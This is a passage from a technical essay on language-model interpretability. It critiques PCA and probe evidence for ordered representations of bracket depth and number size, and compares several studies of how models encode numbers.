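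A single outlier is enough to give PC1 a share that high. Suppose the means for depths 1 to 10 lie one unit apart on a straight line, and the mean for depth 0 lies thirty units from the middle of the line, at right angles to it. The outlier contributes 818 to the total squared distance from the overall mean, and the line contributes 82.5. PC1 therefore points at the outlier and accounts for 91% of the variance, while the order of the other ten depths appears only on PC2. Shuffling those ten along the line would not change PC1's share.

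The similarity matrix doesn't rule out an order among the deeper brackets, because a large vector common to all the means can hide small differences between them. One way to check is to drop depth 0, centre the other ten means and run PCA again on each half of the documents. If the ten fall in the right order in both halves, depth has an ordered representation that the depth-0 outlier was hiding.

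An outlier at depth 0 would also explain the low twist scores. Of the 55 distances between the eleven means, ten involve depth 0. If those ten are large and the rest are close to zero, any head that separates depth 0 from the other depths will have a twist score near 0. In that case, the low scores aren't evidence that the means form an ordered curve the heads could use.

The probe's training accuracy of at least 99% is not very informative. Bassi and Tomar trained it on 4,000 tokens, and these models' hidden states have 2,304 to 3,584 entries, so a linear classifier has enough weights that it could fit the training labels almost perfectly even if they were random. The accuracy of 53 to 57% on new tokens is more informative. It is well above the 9% expected from guessing at random among eleven depths, but if some depths are much more common than others, always guessing the most common one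 would do better than 9%.

Some of the remaining accuracy probably comes from the characters themselves. Bassi and Tomar say that bracket depth is encoded in token identity, because the means for each depth are already well organised at the embedding layer. But these models don't add position to their embeddings, so at that layer a given token, such as a closing parenthesis, has the same vector at every depth. Any difference between the means there must come from different mixtures of tokens at different depths. The artificial half of the data was also flawed because every bracket closed with a round parenthesis, whatever had opened it.

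Even if the depths formed an ordered line, they would differ from the Haiku result. When PC1 holds over 90% of the variance, the means either lie close to a straight line or fall into two groups. The Haiku curve bends, so it needs six components to reach 95%. Both could have an intrinsic dimension of one, but their embedding dimensions differ. Table columns are a better candidate for a straight, ordered line, since PC1 again holds over 90% of the variance and the probe identifies nearly every new token correctly.

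### Why number size looked disordered

Judged only by its number of components, the Haiku curve would be most similar to number size, which Bassi and Tomar describe as diffuse. For number size, PC1 explains 40 to 62% of the variance, and reaching 90% takes four or five components. In an idealised random walk with nine positions, PC1 explains 62% and reaching 90% takes four components, even though the positions follow one another in order. The number of components is therefore not evidence against an order.

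The lack of sparse features that steadily rise or fall is not strong evidence either. None of the top 20 features for number size in the Gemma models does this, but neither do the ten count features in Haiku, which each rise and then fall. The stronger evidence is that the means for Gemma follow no clear path in the plot and its features respond erratically.

Other researchers have found an order in how models represent numbers. In *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) gave models a few examples of a number copied after an equals sign, followed by a new number and another equals sign. They used groups of numbers around powers of ten, such as 81 to 120 and 981 to 1,020. They collected the hidden state on the last equals sign, keeping only the numbers that the model copied correctly.

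In five of six models, position along PC1 had a rank correlation of 0.93 to 0.97 with the number. Large numbers were also closer together than on an ordinary number line. The gap between successive groups is multiplied by a factor $\beta$ with each tenfold increase in the number, where $\beta$ is 10 on an ordinary line and 1 on a logarithmic scale. The fitted values ranged from 0.54 to 1.33.

A rank correlation can be high even when the numbers are only roughly in order. If they formed five equal groups in the right order but were shuffled within each group, the correlation would still be 0.96. Length in tokens may also explain part of the result. AlQuabeh and colleagues repeated the test with random strings of letters that took up as many tokens as the numbers. In Pythia-2.8B, the strings had a correlation of 0.89 and a $\beta$ of 0.53, compared with 0.94 and 0.54 for the numbers. In GPT-2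 Large, the correlation was only 0.11 for the strings but 0.95 for the numbers, so length cannot fully explain the result in that model.

The sixth model, Llama-3.1-8B, had a correlation of only 0.41 on PC1. A method that uses the numbers to choose the direction raised the correlation to 0.93, but the method did equally well on the random letters.

Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, compared distances in the full hidden states instead of using PC1. He put each of 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 in five short sentences and averaged over the sentences. He preregistered his main hypotheses. In Llama-3-8B and Mistral 7B, a logarithmic scale matched the distances better than a linear one in all 16 upper layers. In the best Llama layers, the rank correlations were 0.93 to 0.96 for the logarithmic scale and 0.51 to 0.69 for the linear one. A later test on Qwen-2.5-7B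 gave the same result.

Several differences in method could explain why Bassi and Tomar found no such order:

- **Averaging.** They grouped all numbers with the same power of ten. The group from 1,000 to 9,999 includes many years, so its mean may largely represent dates. Such groups also hide the decimal helix found in arithmetic prompts, because 10 to 99 contains every last digit equally often and the period-10 wave cancels out.
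- **Rarity.** Large numbers are much less common in web text than small ones, so the means for the highest powers of ten may be mostly noise.
- **Tokenisation.** Gemma and Qwen split numbers into single digits. At the first digit of 4812, the model cannot yet know that three more will follow.
- **Task.** A model that has to copy a number needs its value. A model reading a number in a news article may hardly need it.

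Tokenisation alone is unlikely to explain the results. In Cacioli's experiment, Llama's tokeniser encoded nearly every number as one token and Mistral's split numbers into digits, yet both models showed the logarithmic pattern. The number of digits accounted for 8 to 15% of the variation in distances, while the logarithm of the value accounted for 55 to 63%. The controlled sentences may have mattered more, and running them through Gemma-2 and Qwen3-4B would test this.

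Llama and Mistral both showed the logarithmic pattern, but Llama was almost always right about which of two written numbers was larger, while Mistral did no better than chance. Cacioli also shifted Llama's hidden states along the direction for number size. In layer 5, this affected the model's comparisons four times as much as a shift in a random direction, but in layer 23, where the pattern was strongest, the two shifts had nearly the same effect.

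### Similar spectra, different structure

*Convergent Evolution* shows that models can match on one measure and differ on another. It compares a transformer, a Gated DeltaNet (a recent recurrent network) and an LSTM (an older kind of recurrent network), each with about 300 million parameters and trained on the same 10 billion tokens. Their number embeddings all had spikes at periods of 2, 5 and 10. Linear probes for the last digit, scored from 0 for guessing to 100 for perfect, reached 85 on the transformer, 78 on Gated DeltaNet and about 0 on the LSTM, even though the LSTM had more power at period 10 than the transformer.

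Even the raw frequencies of numbers in the training text have these spikes, presumably because people like round numbers. The LSTM's spectrum closely resembles that of the raw frequencies, so the LSTM may have learned little more than which numbers are common.

A small construction from the paper explains how strong waves can coexist with a useless probe. Write each number as $n = r + 10m$, where $r$ is the last digit, and place it on a line at

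$$Ar + Bm$$

The combined power at period 10 and its harmonics depends only on the averages for the ten last digits, and so only on $A$. If $A$ is 1 and $B$ is 0.001, the numbers up to 999 form ten tight clusters, one for each last digit. If $A$ stays at 1 and $B$ is 10, each number is at its own value on a number line. The power is the same in both cases, but in the second a linear classifier can no longer pick out the numbers that end in 2. Per-count means have the same weakness, because they also leave out the spread within each group.

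How the tokeniser splits numbers can also affect whether models develop the same number geometry, even when they have the same architecture and learn the same operation. *Convergent Evolution* describes transformers trained from scratch on addition. When the numbers had up to nine digits, the tokeniser split them into blocks of three, so each block of the answer was a sum modulo 1,000, apart from a possible carry. Every run learned periods of 2, 5 and 10, and the probes were nearly perfectly accurate. When the numbers had up to three digits, each was a single token, and nothing forced the model to work with remainders. The spectra then varied with the training method and the random seed, and the probes stayed near chance.
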